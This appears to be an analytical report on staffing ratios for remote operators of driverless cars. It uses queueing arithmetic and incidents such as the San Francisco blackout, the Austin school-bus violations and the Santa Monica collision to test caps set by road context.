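The main finding of the merging study is that preventing requests for help achieves more than adding supervisors. When driverless cars on the freeway adjusted their speed to make room for one another, a team of supervisors covered 99.9999 percent of the merges that needed a supervisor. The same team covered just over 90 percent when the cars didn't cooperate. Driverless cars made up 30 percent of the traffic in both cases.

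### Requests that arrive together

These models all assume that one car's request is unrelated to the next car's. Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2020), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, dropped that assumption, though for a reason other than citywide emergencies. In the system they studied, a car approaching an uncertain situation sends its data to the centre, software simulates many ways the situation could develop, and a different operator advises on each one. A single disengagement therefore produces a batch of tasks, 100 to 500 in their examples.

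Larger batches of requests increase staffing needs more than a higher rate of requests. Los Angeles has about twice as much traffic as Minneapolis, but in the model it needed only 1.8 times as many operators, because a larger flow of batches varies proportionally less. Doubling the size of each batch doubled the number of operators needed. Daw and colleagues concluded that a planner who treats batches as just a higher average rate of requests will always employ too few operators.

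Their equations apply to the urban-peak example. Suppose the 100 cars still make 200 requests an hour, but in groups of ten, perhaps because a procession has closed a street that ten of them were about to use. The offered load stays at an average of 2.5 requests in hand, but the standard deviation, which measures variation around that average, rises from 1.6 to 3.7. For requests to outnumber operators no more than 1 percent of the time, a simple approximation gives seven operators if requests come singly and 12 if they come in tens. The researchers recommend this approximation only as a guide to intuition. A regulator who saw only the hourly totals could not distinguish the two cases.

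### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut off power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage also caused a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests. The requests backed up, and the delayed answers added to the congestion on the streets.

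Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times during the San Francisco blackout, according to the Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026), an analysis prepared for California's legislature. Some later accounts gave a similar number for vehicles. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, as did Senator Dave Cortese's office in *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, which announced that the legislature had passed a bill prompted partly by the blackout. But Jacobs, in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*, put the fleet at a little over 800 cars in the whole Bay Area. If that is about right, those accounts are wrong, and many cars must have stopped more than once.

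The data on stops also come largely from Waymo. SFMTA, the city's transport agency, told the state regulator that San Francisco's records could not fully show how the cars affected emergency services. SFMTA relied on data that Waymo had shared and on three incidents involving the fire department. SFCTA reported that stopped Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire.

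The backlog included calls from emergency dispatchers and passengers as well as requests from cars. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to have vehicles moved, and one call stayed on hold for 53 minutes, according to the Assembly Committee on Transportation. A passenger in a stationary car told Transport Topics that he gave up on customer support after about three minutes and walked. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo said the surge in requests had also caused the delays on the emergency line. The three kinds of call would normally be mostly unrelated, but they peaked together because they had the same cause.

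Waymo took some time to reduce the load. At 4 p.m. the company said it was still carrying passengers, according to Mass Transit's *CA: Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026). At 5:46 p.m. the mayor, Daniel Lurie, texted Waymo's chief executive about a car blocking a fire engine. The company paused the service at 6 p.m., and the chief executive later wrote that the reported locations had been clear before 7 p.m.

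A shortage of operators may not explain every stop. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reported that mobile data service also failed and that cars lost contact with the company. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS that the cars could have pulled over without a connection, and he blamed regulators for requiring a connection. More operators would not have helped cars that couldn't reach them, and they could not have replaced the crews who, by SFCTA's count, had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. But Waymo attributed the delays to a surge in requests that did get through, so the queue was at least part of the problem.

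### Why a cap based on averages fails

The day's total of requests may not have been very large. If each of the 7,000 signals had required a 30-second confirmation, the total would have been about 58 hours of work, enough to keep 15 operators busy if spread evenly over four hours. Waymo had about 70 people on duty two months later. If it had as many that day, it had several times the number this average would require.

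An average request rate does not show how many requests arrive at the busiest moment. If 800 cars had each sent a question that took 30 seconds to answer, all at the same time, 70 operators would have needed about six minutes to answer them and could not have helped cars in any other city during that time. The delays could also have led to more requests, because a car waiting at a junction blocks other traffic, including other Waymo cars that may then ask for help.

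The urban-peak example fails in the same way. Its seven operators can answer at most 560 requests an hour, or 5.6 for each of the 100 vehicles. If a blackout raised the rate from two requests per vehicle to eight, the queue would grow by 240 requests an hour, and a car that asked for help at the end of the first hour would wait about 26 minutes. The service would still comply with a cap of 15 vehicles per operator, because the cap does not depend on how many requests the vehicles make.

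A stricter cap would shorten the queue without removing it. Suppose all 100 cars ask for help at once and each request takes exactly 45 seconds. With seven operators, the last car waits ten and a half minutes. With 20 operators handling five cars each, it waits three minutes. To answer 99 of the 100 cars within 10 seconds, the company would need 99 operators, almost as many people as it would need to put a driver in every car.

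The same arithmetic applies nationally. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compares Goodall's 19,072 operators with an emergency in which 147,000 vehicles need remote drivers at once, and concludes that there would be too few operators. The comparison understates the shortage, because most of the 19,072 would be off duty. At five minutes per vehicle, the roughly 5,600 operators on the day shift would need more than two hours to handle all the vehicles.

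Engineering professor Missy Cummings called for federal rules that guarantee backup remote operations in a catastrophic failure in response to the blackout, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Backup staff would help most in an emergency that lasts for hours, because off-duty operators would have time to log in. They would help little in the first ten minutes unless the company paid them to be on standby. Companies have less excuse for having too few operators during scheduled events. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reported gridlock involving Waymo cars during the city's Fourth of July celebrations, and Goodall lists holidays among the events for which a company can schedule extra operators.

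Waymo responded mainly by reducing the number of requests. It had introduced the confirmation checks when its fleet was small. After the blackout, it began sending its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This is consistent with the merging study's finding that preventing requests achieves more than adding staff, and it costs less than hundreds of standby operators. But it also removes a human check at junctions where the lights have failed, so its safety depends on how often those checks had caught a mistake, a figure Waymo has not published.

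The update also covers only blackouts. An earthquake or a flood could cause hundreds of cars to request help with other problems. Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told Cyprus Mail that regulators should now require proof that companies can handle an earthquake. A staffing ratio cannot provide that proof, but a company could provide some of it by simulating an event in which every car requests help at once and nobody answers for ten minutes, and reporting how many cars would get out of the way on their own.

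## Setting a cap for each context from risk and consequence

The staffing example based its caps on how often cars ask for help and how long each request takes. People who want tighter staffing near schools usually have another reason, which is that a mistake there could injure or kill a child. The word "risk" covers both reasons and runs together four quantities:

1. Frequency: how often a vehicle needs help.
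2. Urgency: how soon the help must arrive.
3. Harm: how bad a late or wrong answer is.
4. Influence: whether a remote person can change the outcome.

The queueing calculation includes the first two factors as the request rate and the longest acceptable wait. It leaves out harm, and instead of estimating influence, it assumes that a prompt answer solves the problem.

### How the three contexts rank

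If a driverless car near a school has stopped for a bus or a crossing guard and cannot tell when to go, it can wait a minute or two for a remote operator with little harm. But when a child runs out between stopped cars, the car has about a second to react, which is too short for a remote operator to help. The harm then depends mostly on speed. Brian Tefft of the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety estimated in 2011, from American crashes in the 1990s, that a pedestrian's average risk of severe injury is 10 percent at an impact speed of 16 mph, 25 percent at 23 mph, 50 percent at 31 mph and 90 percent at 46 mph. School-zone limits of 15 to 25 mph keep cars at the lower end of that range.

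In peak city traffic, a late answer mostly causes delay, though sometimes other people bear the consequences. During the San Francisco blackout, stopped cars held up an ambulance and fire crews. School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* describes a police officer in Austin who had to leave the scene of a mass shooting to move a stalled Waymo. A remote assistant is best placed to solve problems like these, because the car is standing still and needs directions.

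Freeway crashes are severe, and a remote operator has very little time to prevent one. In *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*, Baron quotes Pierre Kreitmann, an engineering director at Waymo, as saying that at freeway speeds "collisions are higher severity". A car at 65 mph has nearly seven times the kinetic energy of the same car at 25 mph, and it covers 95 feet a second. For their merging model, Hickert and colleagues assumed, based on an earlier study, that a person needs five to eight seconds to take control of a vehicle safely. In that time the car travels 480 to 760 feet. Network delay adds little by comparison. Waymo told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that one-way delays average 150 milliseconds for its American assistants and 250 for those overseas, or 14 and 24 feet of travel at 65 mph.

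A driverless car's usual fallback is to stop, which is much less safe on a freeway than on a slower road. Suppose a driver behind takes 2.5 seconds to react and then brakes at about a third of the force of gravity. That driver needs about 150 feet to stop at 25 mph and about 640 feet at 65 mph. If a bend or a truck hides the stopped car until the last 400 feet, the driver on the freeway will hit it or swerve. Software that avoids stopping on fast roads can also be dangerous. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo recalled its software because on higher-speed roads a car might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop.

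| | School zone | Urban peak | Freeway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency (assumed requests per vehicle per hour) | 4 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Urgency | Low once the car has stopped; about a second if a child runs out | Seconds to minutes, before the car blocks others | A few seconds at speed; immediate if the car has stopped in a lane |
| Harm | Severe if the answer is wrong, slight if it is late | Mostly delay, but serious if an ambulance is behind | Severe in both cases |
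| Influence | High for a stopped car's question, none in a sudden emergency | High | High before the car reaches a hazard, low at speed |

The order of the tiers depends on which row sets it. Ranking by frequency gives the school zone the strictest cap and the freeway the most lenient. Ranking by the harm of a late answer reverses that order, because a car can usually wait safely outside a school but not in a freeway lane. Ranking by the harm of a wrong answer puts both the school zone and the freeway above city traffic. If the aim is to put operators where they can do the most good, there is a case for giving city traffic the strictest cap.

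Freeways may also be too varied for a single tier. Hickert and colleagues list both construction sites and school zones as accident-prone "hotspots" where remote supervision might be useful. A stretch of freeway with workers behind cones is probably more like a street outside a school than like an open freeway.

### A rule for consequence

Harm can enter the calculation through a rule that applies one limit to every context:

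request rate × chance of a late answer × harm if late ≤ limit

The acceptable share of late answers in each context is the risk limit divided by the product of the request rate and the harm from a late answer. Where requests are frequent or a late answer does serious harm, that share is small and the context needs more operators.

The worked example weights the harm of a late answer at 1 in city traffic, 5 near a school and 10 on a freeway. These weights are assumptions, like the request rates, and 5 is high for a school because most cars waiting there will be standing still. "Late" again means a wait of more than 10 seconds. In city traffic, with 2 requests per vehicle-hour, the earlier target of 1 percent late answers allows 2 × 0.01 × 1, or 0.02 units of harm per vehicle-hour, and the rule applies that limit in every context. Near a school, with 4 requests per vehicle-hour, the share of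 answers that may be late is therefore 0.02 / (4 × 5), or 0.1 percent.

| Context | Harm if late (assumed) | Tolerated share of late answers | Operators for 100 vehicles | Vehicles per operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban peak | 1 | 1% | 7 | about 14 |
| School zone | 5 | 0.1% | 15 | about 7 |
| School zone, ten times the harm | 50 | 0.01% | 18 | about 6 |
| Freeway | 10 | 1% | 2 | 50 |
| Freeway, ten times the harm | 100 | 0.1% | 3 | about 33 |

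Cutting the tolerated share of late answers near schools from 1 percent to 0.1 percent raises the number of operators only from 13 to 15, so vehicles per operator fall from about 8 to about 7. The increase is small because each extra operator in this range removes more than 60 percent of the remaining long waits. With 13 operators, 0.75 percent of requests wait too long, compared with 0.28 percent with 14 and just under 0.1 percent with 15. Even a late answer 50 times as harmful as one in city traffic would justify only 18 operators. The danger of late answers could not justify a legal limit of three vehicles per operator near schools, or 33 operators for these 100 cars, because practically no request would be late with about 20.

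The cap therefore depends far more on the request rate than on the harm weights. A regulator who misjudged the harm near schools by a factor of ten would be off by three operators out of 15. If cars near schools made eight requests an hour instead of four, the same rule would require 25 operators, or one for every four vehicles. The companies refused to give Senator Markey their request rates, so a regulator with the right harm weights could still set the cap badly wrong.

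The result also depends on whether the limit is set per hour or per mile. The example uses harm per hour, but safety statistics are often given per mile. If cars average 15 mph near schools and 60 mph on freeways, switching to harm per mile makes the school-zone limit four times as strict relative to the freeway's. The school zone would then need 17 operators instead of 15.

An economist might object to a single limit, because each additional operator should go where he or she would prevent the most harm. In the example, one more operator would prevent about 1.3 units of harm an hour near schools, 1.3 on the freeway and 0.9 in city traffic. These figures are close enough that the single limit causes little extra harm here, but they could differ more at other request rates.

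A more serious weakness is that the queueing formula measures lateness only by the wait until an operator picks up a request. The operator then has to look at the scene, understand it and answer, which takes a minute on average in the school-zone example. If the deadline passes before anyone could answer, every answer is late, however many operators there are. A company can then meet the limit only by making such requests rarer or less dangerous, or by keeping its cars off that road.

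### Applying the caps to a whole fleet

Once each context has a cap, a company that pools its operators divides the number of vehicles in each context by that context's cap, adds the results, and must keep at least that many operators on duty at all times. With 100 vehicles in each of the three contexts and the stricter school-zone cap, it needs 15 + 7 + 2 = 24 operators. When school starts and the 100 cars in the school zone move from the urban tier to the school tier, the same fleet needs eight more operators.

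The sum still overstates how many operators a pool needs. By the same averaging shortcut as before, 19 operators in one pool would keep late answers below 0.1 percent in all three contexts. Also, no operators in the sum are reserved for school zones, so answering school-zone requests first might protect children more than the five extra operators would.

Drone regulation offers a precedent for scaling safety requirements by place. Under the Specific Operations Risk Assessment, which European authorities use for riskier flights, a drone operator works out a ground risk class from the drone's size and speed and the density of people below. A denser population raises the class, and operators in a higher class must provide stronger proof of safety. They can lower the class with measures that reduce the harm of a crash, such as a parachute. The requirements scale with harm, as advocates of strict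 school-zone caps want, but the class does not determine how many drones a pilot may handle. It sets a standard for the whole operation, and staffing is only one way to help meet it.

### Freeway construction zones

Waymo's freeway incidents in 2026 test the rule where the remote operator's influence is weakest. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives the company's account. In April, six Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones closing off a lane where construction was under way. Waymo found that the software had either failed to recognise the zones or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The company restricted freeway driving, updated the software and resumed service on 25 June.

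It happened again on 5 November, when three Waymo cars entered a closed section of U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on a San Francisco freeway. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then called Waymo's driverless cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them from all the state's freeways from 11 November, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reported that Waymo also suspended freeway rides in its other markets. The company said the recent encounters on Route 101 had involved no injuries or collisions.

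A car that fails to recognise a construction zone does not request help there. Its request rate is zero, so the consequence rule would count no harm even as the car drove towards road workers, because the rule covers only danger that leads to a request. Any cap for remote assistants has the same gap. A remote monitor might notice the cones, but only if they were watching that car during the few seconds that mattered.

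Operators could help more once a car is inside a closure. Waymo's remedy included changes to "enable more Remote Assistance capability" in that situation, along with better information about planned closures. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the May incidents, told CBS News that his car sped up as it passed construction signs and flashing lights. It eventually left the highway for a residential neighbourhood, with police in pursuit. An episode of that length may give an operator time to help, and several cars entering the same closure would need help at the same time. That could justify extra staff for freeways with road works, but extra staff would not keep the cars out of closures. California excluded the cars instead, which amounts to a cap of zero vehicles.

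### The Austin school buses

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals. Between the start of the 2025–26 school year and late January, Waymo received at least two dozen violations in Austin because its cars failed to do so, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. The Atlanta school district had recorded nine more since May 2025, Blad (2026) reported in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*. Press reports had already led NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, to open an inquiry in October, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

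The first known cause was a software fault, unrelated to remote operators. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025 changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. Some cars stopped or slowed for a bus, then drove on because the software determined that they were in its way. Waymo linked 12 citations to this fault, none involving a collision, and updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. Assigning one operator to every car could have prevented these violations only if the operators had been watching and able to intervene.

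On 20 November, after the update was complete, Austin ISD (2025), the city's school district, demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3:00 to 7:00 in the afternoon. Like California's freeway ban, the demand would have kept the vehicles off the road, and it did not mention adding operators. Waymo refused, and the violations continued.

The most informative of these incidents took place at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate, describes the sequence in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A bus had stopped on a street with two through-lanes in each direction, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three other vehicles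 then passed the bus. The Waymo sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth vehicle passed, the assistant answered "No". The Waymo drove on while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind followed it.

The assistant's answer was wrong, but nothing published so far suggests that it was late. The car was already in a safe state and could have remained in it. Fewer vehicles per operator would have helped only if the assistant was rushing because other vehicles were waiting, or was tired after a busy morning. Either is possible, and the NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. But Waymo's assistants take one request at a time from a pool, so a stricter cap would give them more idle time between requests without changing what they see when a request arrives.

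A wrong answer needs its own term in the consequence rule:

request rate × (chance of a late answer × harm if late + chance of a wrong answer × harm if wrong) ≤ limit

Suppose 1 percent of answers in the school-zone example are wrong. The 100 cars make 400 requests an hour, so four requests an hour get a wrong answer. With 13 operators, another three an hour wait too long. With 15 operators, the long waits fall to about 0.4 an hour, but there are still four wrong answers. Cars that wait too long are mostly standing still, while cars given a wrong answer may be moving past children.

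Better training or a better question might reduce those errors. The prompt combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, and a "No" could have answered either. Senator Markey's office asked whether the assistant held an American driving licence and whether network delay had produced an outdated picture, but neither licensing nor delay looks like a strong explanation. Waymo lets only assistants overseas work without an American licence, and this one was in Michigan. The stop arms were out when the car stopped and still out when it passed, so even a picture several seconds old should have shown them.

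Requiring a second assistant to agree before the car moves would catch some mistakes that training doesn't prevent. The two assistants' errors would often coincide because they would see the same video and the same ambiguous question, so both would be wrong more often than the one time in 10,000 expected if each made independent errors 1 percent of the time. The extra staffing is modest if the company double-checks only questions about buses and crossings. If those made up a tenth of school-zone requests, the offered load would rise by a tenth, and the company would need 14 operators instead of 13 to meet the original 1 percent target. Checking every school-zone request twice would take 22. This calculation is simplified because it counts the second check as a separate request, but selective checking still looks like a better use of one operator than tightening the cap generally.

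The simplest remedy is a default stop that no single person can override. The car would stay stopped until its sensors showed that the bus's stop arms had folded and its lights had gone out. This would sometimes hold up traffic, and a jammed stop arm could strand the car, so someone would need authority to release it after a further check. A signal from the bus would help with that check because it would not depend on anyone's reading of the video. School Bus Fleet describes a HAAS Alert product that already warns approaching drivers of stopped buses.

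The companies told Markey that their software can reject dangerous advice, which would be a form of default stop, but on 12 January it did not reject this advice. His office was right to treat the event as evidence against that assurance, though one failure is not enough to tell how often the software catches bad advice.

In its defence, Waymo says its cars pass safely through thousands of school bus encounters a week. Its safety chief, Mauricio Peña, told CBS News that its record around buses is better than that of human drivers, who he said had committed more than 10,000 violations a year in Austin. The two totals don't show whose record is better without the number of encounters behind each. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on 12 January were not Waymo's, but one morning at one bus stop is too small a sample to compare them.

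Carnegie Mellon engineer Philip Koopman noted that the recall had not fully fixed the problem (Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*), and later events supported him. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reported that a Waymo had illegally passed an Austin bus on 25 March while children were boarding. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reported that federal regulators opened a review of the remedy in November 2026, covering 2,895 vehicles, because most of the incidents had come after Waymo completed the update. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March and credited "significant improvements to vehicle behaviour". If Waymo is right, the gain came largely from changes to the cars.

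### The Santa Monica collision

A case from the same month shows that remote staffing may matter little to a collision near a school. On the morning of 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl on her way to an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NHTSA's first summary, in *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), said she ran from behind a double-parked SUV. But the video evidence in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) shows that she got out of the last of five cars queuing at a stop sign and ran between it and the SUV in front, into the path of the Waymo coming the other way at 17 mph. She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

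Waymo said the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. That takes roughly three-quarters of a second at a typical hard-braking rate of about 0.7 g. Even an operator watching only that car would have needed several times as long to take control. The car also had no time to request advice, so a stricter cap on vehicles per operator would not have changed the impact.

A lower speed might have prevented the collision, which happened in a 25 mph school zone about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph one. By Waymo's figures, the car braked from 17 mph to 6 mph before hitting the child. Braking distance is proportional to the square of speed, so the same braking over the same distance could have stopped a car travelling at 15 mph just short of her (15² is 225, while 17² − 6² is 253). This calculation is rough, because the child was moving too and the slower car would have arrived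 slightly later. Still, it suggests that extending the 15 mph limit past the school's side street would have helped her more than any change in a control centre.

Waymo also cited a model in which an attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph, Blad reported. An impact at 14 mph carries more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph, so if the model is right, the software's quick reaction made the collision much less severe. But the comparison leaves out the possibility that a careful driver would already have slowed down on seeing children, a crossing guard and a line of cars outside a school. NHTSA is investigating whether the car showed "appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time.

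The NTSB reports that after the collision, a remote assistant in Novi called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until the police arrived. A company needs someone free to do this at once, near a school or anywhere else. A cap makes that more likely, but a regulator could require it directly by setting a maximum time between a collision and the emergency call.

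## Detecting a change of context and reassigning operators

Tiered caps need a trigger, which is a location, a time or a live signal that moves a vehicle or an area into another tier. The company must then bring in operators in time to help. Detecting the trigger and bringing in operators both take time, and a car may drive past a school in less than a minute.

### Map zones and timetables

The simplest trigger is a geofence, a boundary drawn on a digital map. A car continuously compares its position with the boundary, so it detects a crossing almost at once. Freeways suit this method because cars can enter them only by ramps.

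California already applies a map-based rule to large driverless trucks. According to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, trucks rated at 10,001 pounds or more may use local roads with limits of 25 mph or less only on a direct route between depots, charging stations and similar sites. The department wanted to limit their use of complex places such as residential neighbourhoods, school zones and urban cores. Speed limits are easy to check but don't always identify such places. The rule covers a quiet dead-end lane, for example, and misses a school on a 35 mph road. The department had also planned to make companies submit a list of every local road they would use, but dropped this after companies objected that the lists would be a burden to maintain.

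A geofence alone also doesn't account for the time of day. If the street outside a school is busy for two hours on each of the roughly 180 days in an American school year, it is busy for about 360 hours, or 4 percent of the year. A permanent school-zone tier would be unnecessary the other 96 percent of the time.

Adding a timetable removes most of those hours. California DMV's *Express Terms*, the text of the state's new regulations, includes road type and time-of-day restrictions in its definition of an operational design domain, so a permit can already combine place and time. A timetable has no delay on an ordinary day, but it depends on an accurate calendar. A rule covering every weekday would apply on about 260 days a year, including 80 when the school was closed. It would also miss an early dismissal or an evening concert unless the school notified the company.

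The length of the window matters too. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stay off the road for a total of 8 hours 10 minutes a day. Over 180 days, that is 1,470 hours, about four times the total for the two-hour window, presumably because school buses are out for much longer than the school gates are busy.

### Live signals

Live signals can catch what maps and calendars leave out. The delays in the table are rough estimates based on how each trigger works.

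| Trigger | Source of the data | Delay | Missed alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map zone | Road maps, school addresses, speed limits | None on the road; longer when the map is out of date | Temporary or moving hazards | Quiet hours |
| School timetable | School calendar and opening hours | None | Early dismissals, evening events | Closures missing from the calendar |
| Flashing school beacon | The car's cameras or a message from the beacon | Seconds | Broken or hidden beacons | A timer still running on a day off |
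| Stopped school bus | The car's cameras or a transmitter on the bus | About a second by camera, several seconds by transmitter | Hidden buses, buses without a transmitter | Parked buses with lights flashing |
| Traffic speed | Movements of phones and cars | Several minutes | Streets with few vehicles | A long queue at one red light |
| Signal outage | The fleet's own cars, the city or the power company | Seconds to many minutes | A fault at one junction that no car has reached | A working light hidden by glare or a truck |
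| Jump in requests | The company's own records | A minute or more | Dangers the cars don't recognise | Chance clusters of requests |

Some of these signals can have the same errors as the timetable. School beacons often run on a programmed timer, so a beacon may flash on a snow day unless someone switches it off. Transport agencies already send road closures to mapping services automatically, according to *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, so closures can reach cars faster than might be expected, but only if the agency knows about them.

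Reports from the public may come too late to serve as a trigger. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) counted 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight on the day of the blackout, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service.

The company can detect a change sooner from its own request records. In the urban-peak example, 100 cars make 200 requests an hour, or about 17 every five minutes. Suppose the software raises an alarm when it counts 30 in the past five minutes. If a power cut quadrupled the rate, the alarm would sound after about 80 seconds, when only about five requests would be waiting. But quick detection helps only if the company has people ready to respond. If off-duty operators took half an hour to log in after the alarm, the queue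 would grow to 120.

The rate of false alarms depends on how requests arrive. If they arrive independently, about one in 500 ordinary five-minute periods has 30 or more requests. Checking every five minutes during a four-hour daily peak would then produce a false alarm about every ten days. If requests come in groups of ten, with the same hourly total, almost a quarter of ordinary periods reach 30. A company would therefore have to set the threshold from its own records, and a single threshold written into law would suit few fleets.

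This alarm would also miss dangers that the cars fail to notice, such as the freeway construction zones.

A map of bus stops and a timetable cannot reliably show where a school bus is stopped, because buses run late and change routes. If a bus reported its position every ten seconds, a car approaching at 40 km/h (25 mph) would travel 111 metres between reports. The car's cameras would often detect the bus sooner. Even with perfect detection, the bus may pull away before a company can assign another operator. The car's software therefore needs a rule for stopped buses, such as staying put until the stop arms fold. A staffing tier can cover school buses only if it applies to the whole district during the hours they run.

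### California's emergency geofencing messages

California has a legally binding way to signal a change in road context in real time, although it controls where cars go and not how many operators support them. Under Assembly Bill 1777, a 2024 law, a police officer, firefighter or dispatcher may send a company an emergency geofencing message. The message identifies an area by address, junction or coordinates and gives an initial duration, which the official can extend. Within two minutes of receiving it, the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* (2026) gives 1 July 2026 as the start date for the state's emergency response rules.

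A car at 40 km/h travels about 1.3 km in the two minutes a Californian company has to issue a direction. Austin officials email similar requests to companies, asking them to keep cars at least 1,000 feet away from a major incident for at least an hour, as FOX 7 Austin's *Austin first responders raise concerns about self-driving vehicles* reported. A circle of that radius is about 610 metres across, so a car at that speed could enter it after the message arrived, drive straight through in 55 seconds and leave before California's deadline.

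The company's duty also ends once it gives the direction. An earlier draft of the regulations prohibited driverless cars from operating in the area until the public agency let them back in. After companies objected that this went beyond the law, California DMV reworded it as a duty to "issue direction" to the fleet. Yet California DMV told the public in its press release, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), that any car inside the zone must exit and no others may enter, and that violations could lead to permit restrictions or suspension. That is a stronger rule than the definition in the regulations supports, because a company could meet its duty by giving the order on time and still have a car blocking the street.

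Two incidents in San Francisco before the duty took effect show why this matters. According to SFMTA, the city sent messages during the blackout, at 5:32 and 5:37 p.m., to avoid the area of a fire near Grant Avenue. A Waymo then blocked a fire unit on its way there. A dispatcher phoned Waymo's emergency line at 5:43, and a dispatcher was still on hold at 5:53, 21 minutes after the first message. The car may have become stuck before that message went out, in which case it needed a person to move it. On 8 June 2025, dispatchers had spent 38 minutes on five calls to Waymo after similar messages, and the city says the company acted only after the mayor sent a text.

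Some cars cannot leave an area when told to. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymos stalled in gridlock after San Francisco's fireworks, and several ran out of battery (The Next Web, *Waymo's robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4*, 2026). KQED (2026) reported that more than 30 became stuck in the only parking area for the show.

Senate Bill 1246, which the legislature passed partly in response to the blackout, became law on 30 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's bill-tracking page, *SB 1246: Autonomous vehicles* (2026). From July 2028, it will require companies to acknowledge each emergency message within two minutes, so a dispatcher would at least know whether to keep trying. It would be more useful if companies also reported, a few minutes later, how many cars remained inside the area and which of them could not move.

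The same channel could carry notices of tier changes. A school could send its location, the new closing time and an expected duration, and the company would count nearby cars in the stricter tier for that period. Current law covers only emergencies, so an early dismissal would need a separate rule. Any message that turns cars around should also alert the control centre, because several of them may need directions at once.

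### Handing a vehicle to another operator

A careful reassignment has six steps:

1. Forecast: the company estimates how many cars will enter the stricter tier, using booked trips and past demand.
2. Trigger: a place, time or live signal confirms the change.
3. Choice of operator: software finds someone with the right certification and enough spare capacity.
4. Transfer of information: the new operator receives the car's position, video and planned path, along with any advice it has already had.
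5. Confirmation: the new operator accepts the car, and the previous one remains responsible until then.
6. Release: the previous operator gives up the car and turns to other work.

Skipping the confirmation is dangerous because each operator may think the other is responsible for the car. Without the release, both operators keep watching it, which wastes capacity.

These steps apply mainly to remote monitors, each of whom has a set of cars. A remote assistant usually starts with a car that has already stopped. *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) uses interviews with experts to describe the sequence. The car alerts an operator while it makes a safe manoeuvre, usually a stop. The operator connects, assesses the scene, and chooses whether to advise the car or drive it remotely. After the car resumes driving itself, the operator watches it for a while before disconnecting.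 This period should count as handling time, because the operator cannot give full attention to another car until it ends.

The interviews left open whether the operator should request control or the car should switch to remote operation automatically and wait for commands. A company would have to settle this before measuring its handover times, because the choice determines when the operator becomes responsible.

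### How long it takes to understand a scene

The timing depends heavily on how long an operator takes to understand an unfamiliar street, but the best-known measurements come from drivers inside the car. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of studies in which a driver takes over from automation, found average takeover times from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds across studies. Drivers reacted faster in urgent situations and more slowly when they had been doing another task. Understanding the situation is also harder than taking the wheel. Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) cite research in which visually distracted drivers needed about seven seconds to regain awareness of their surroundings.

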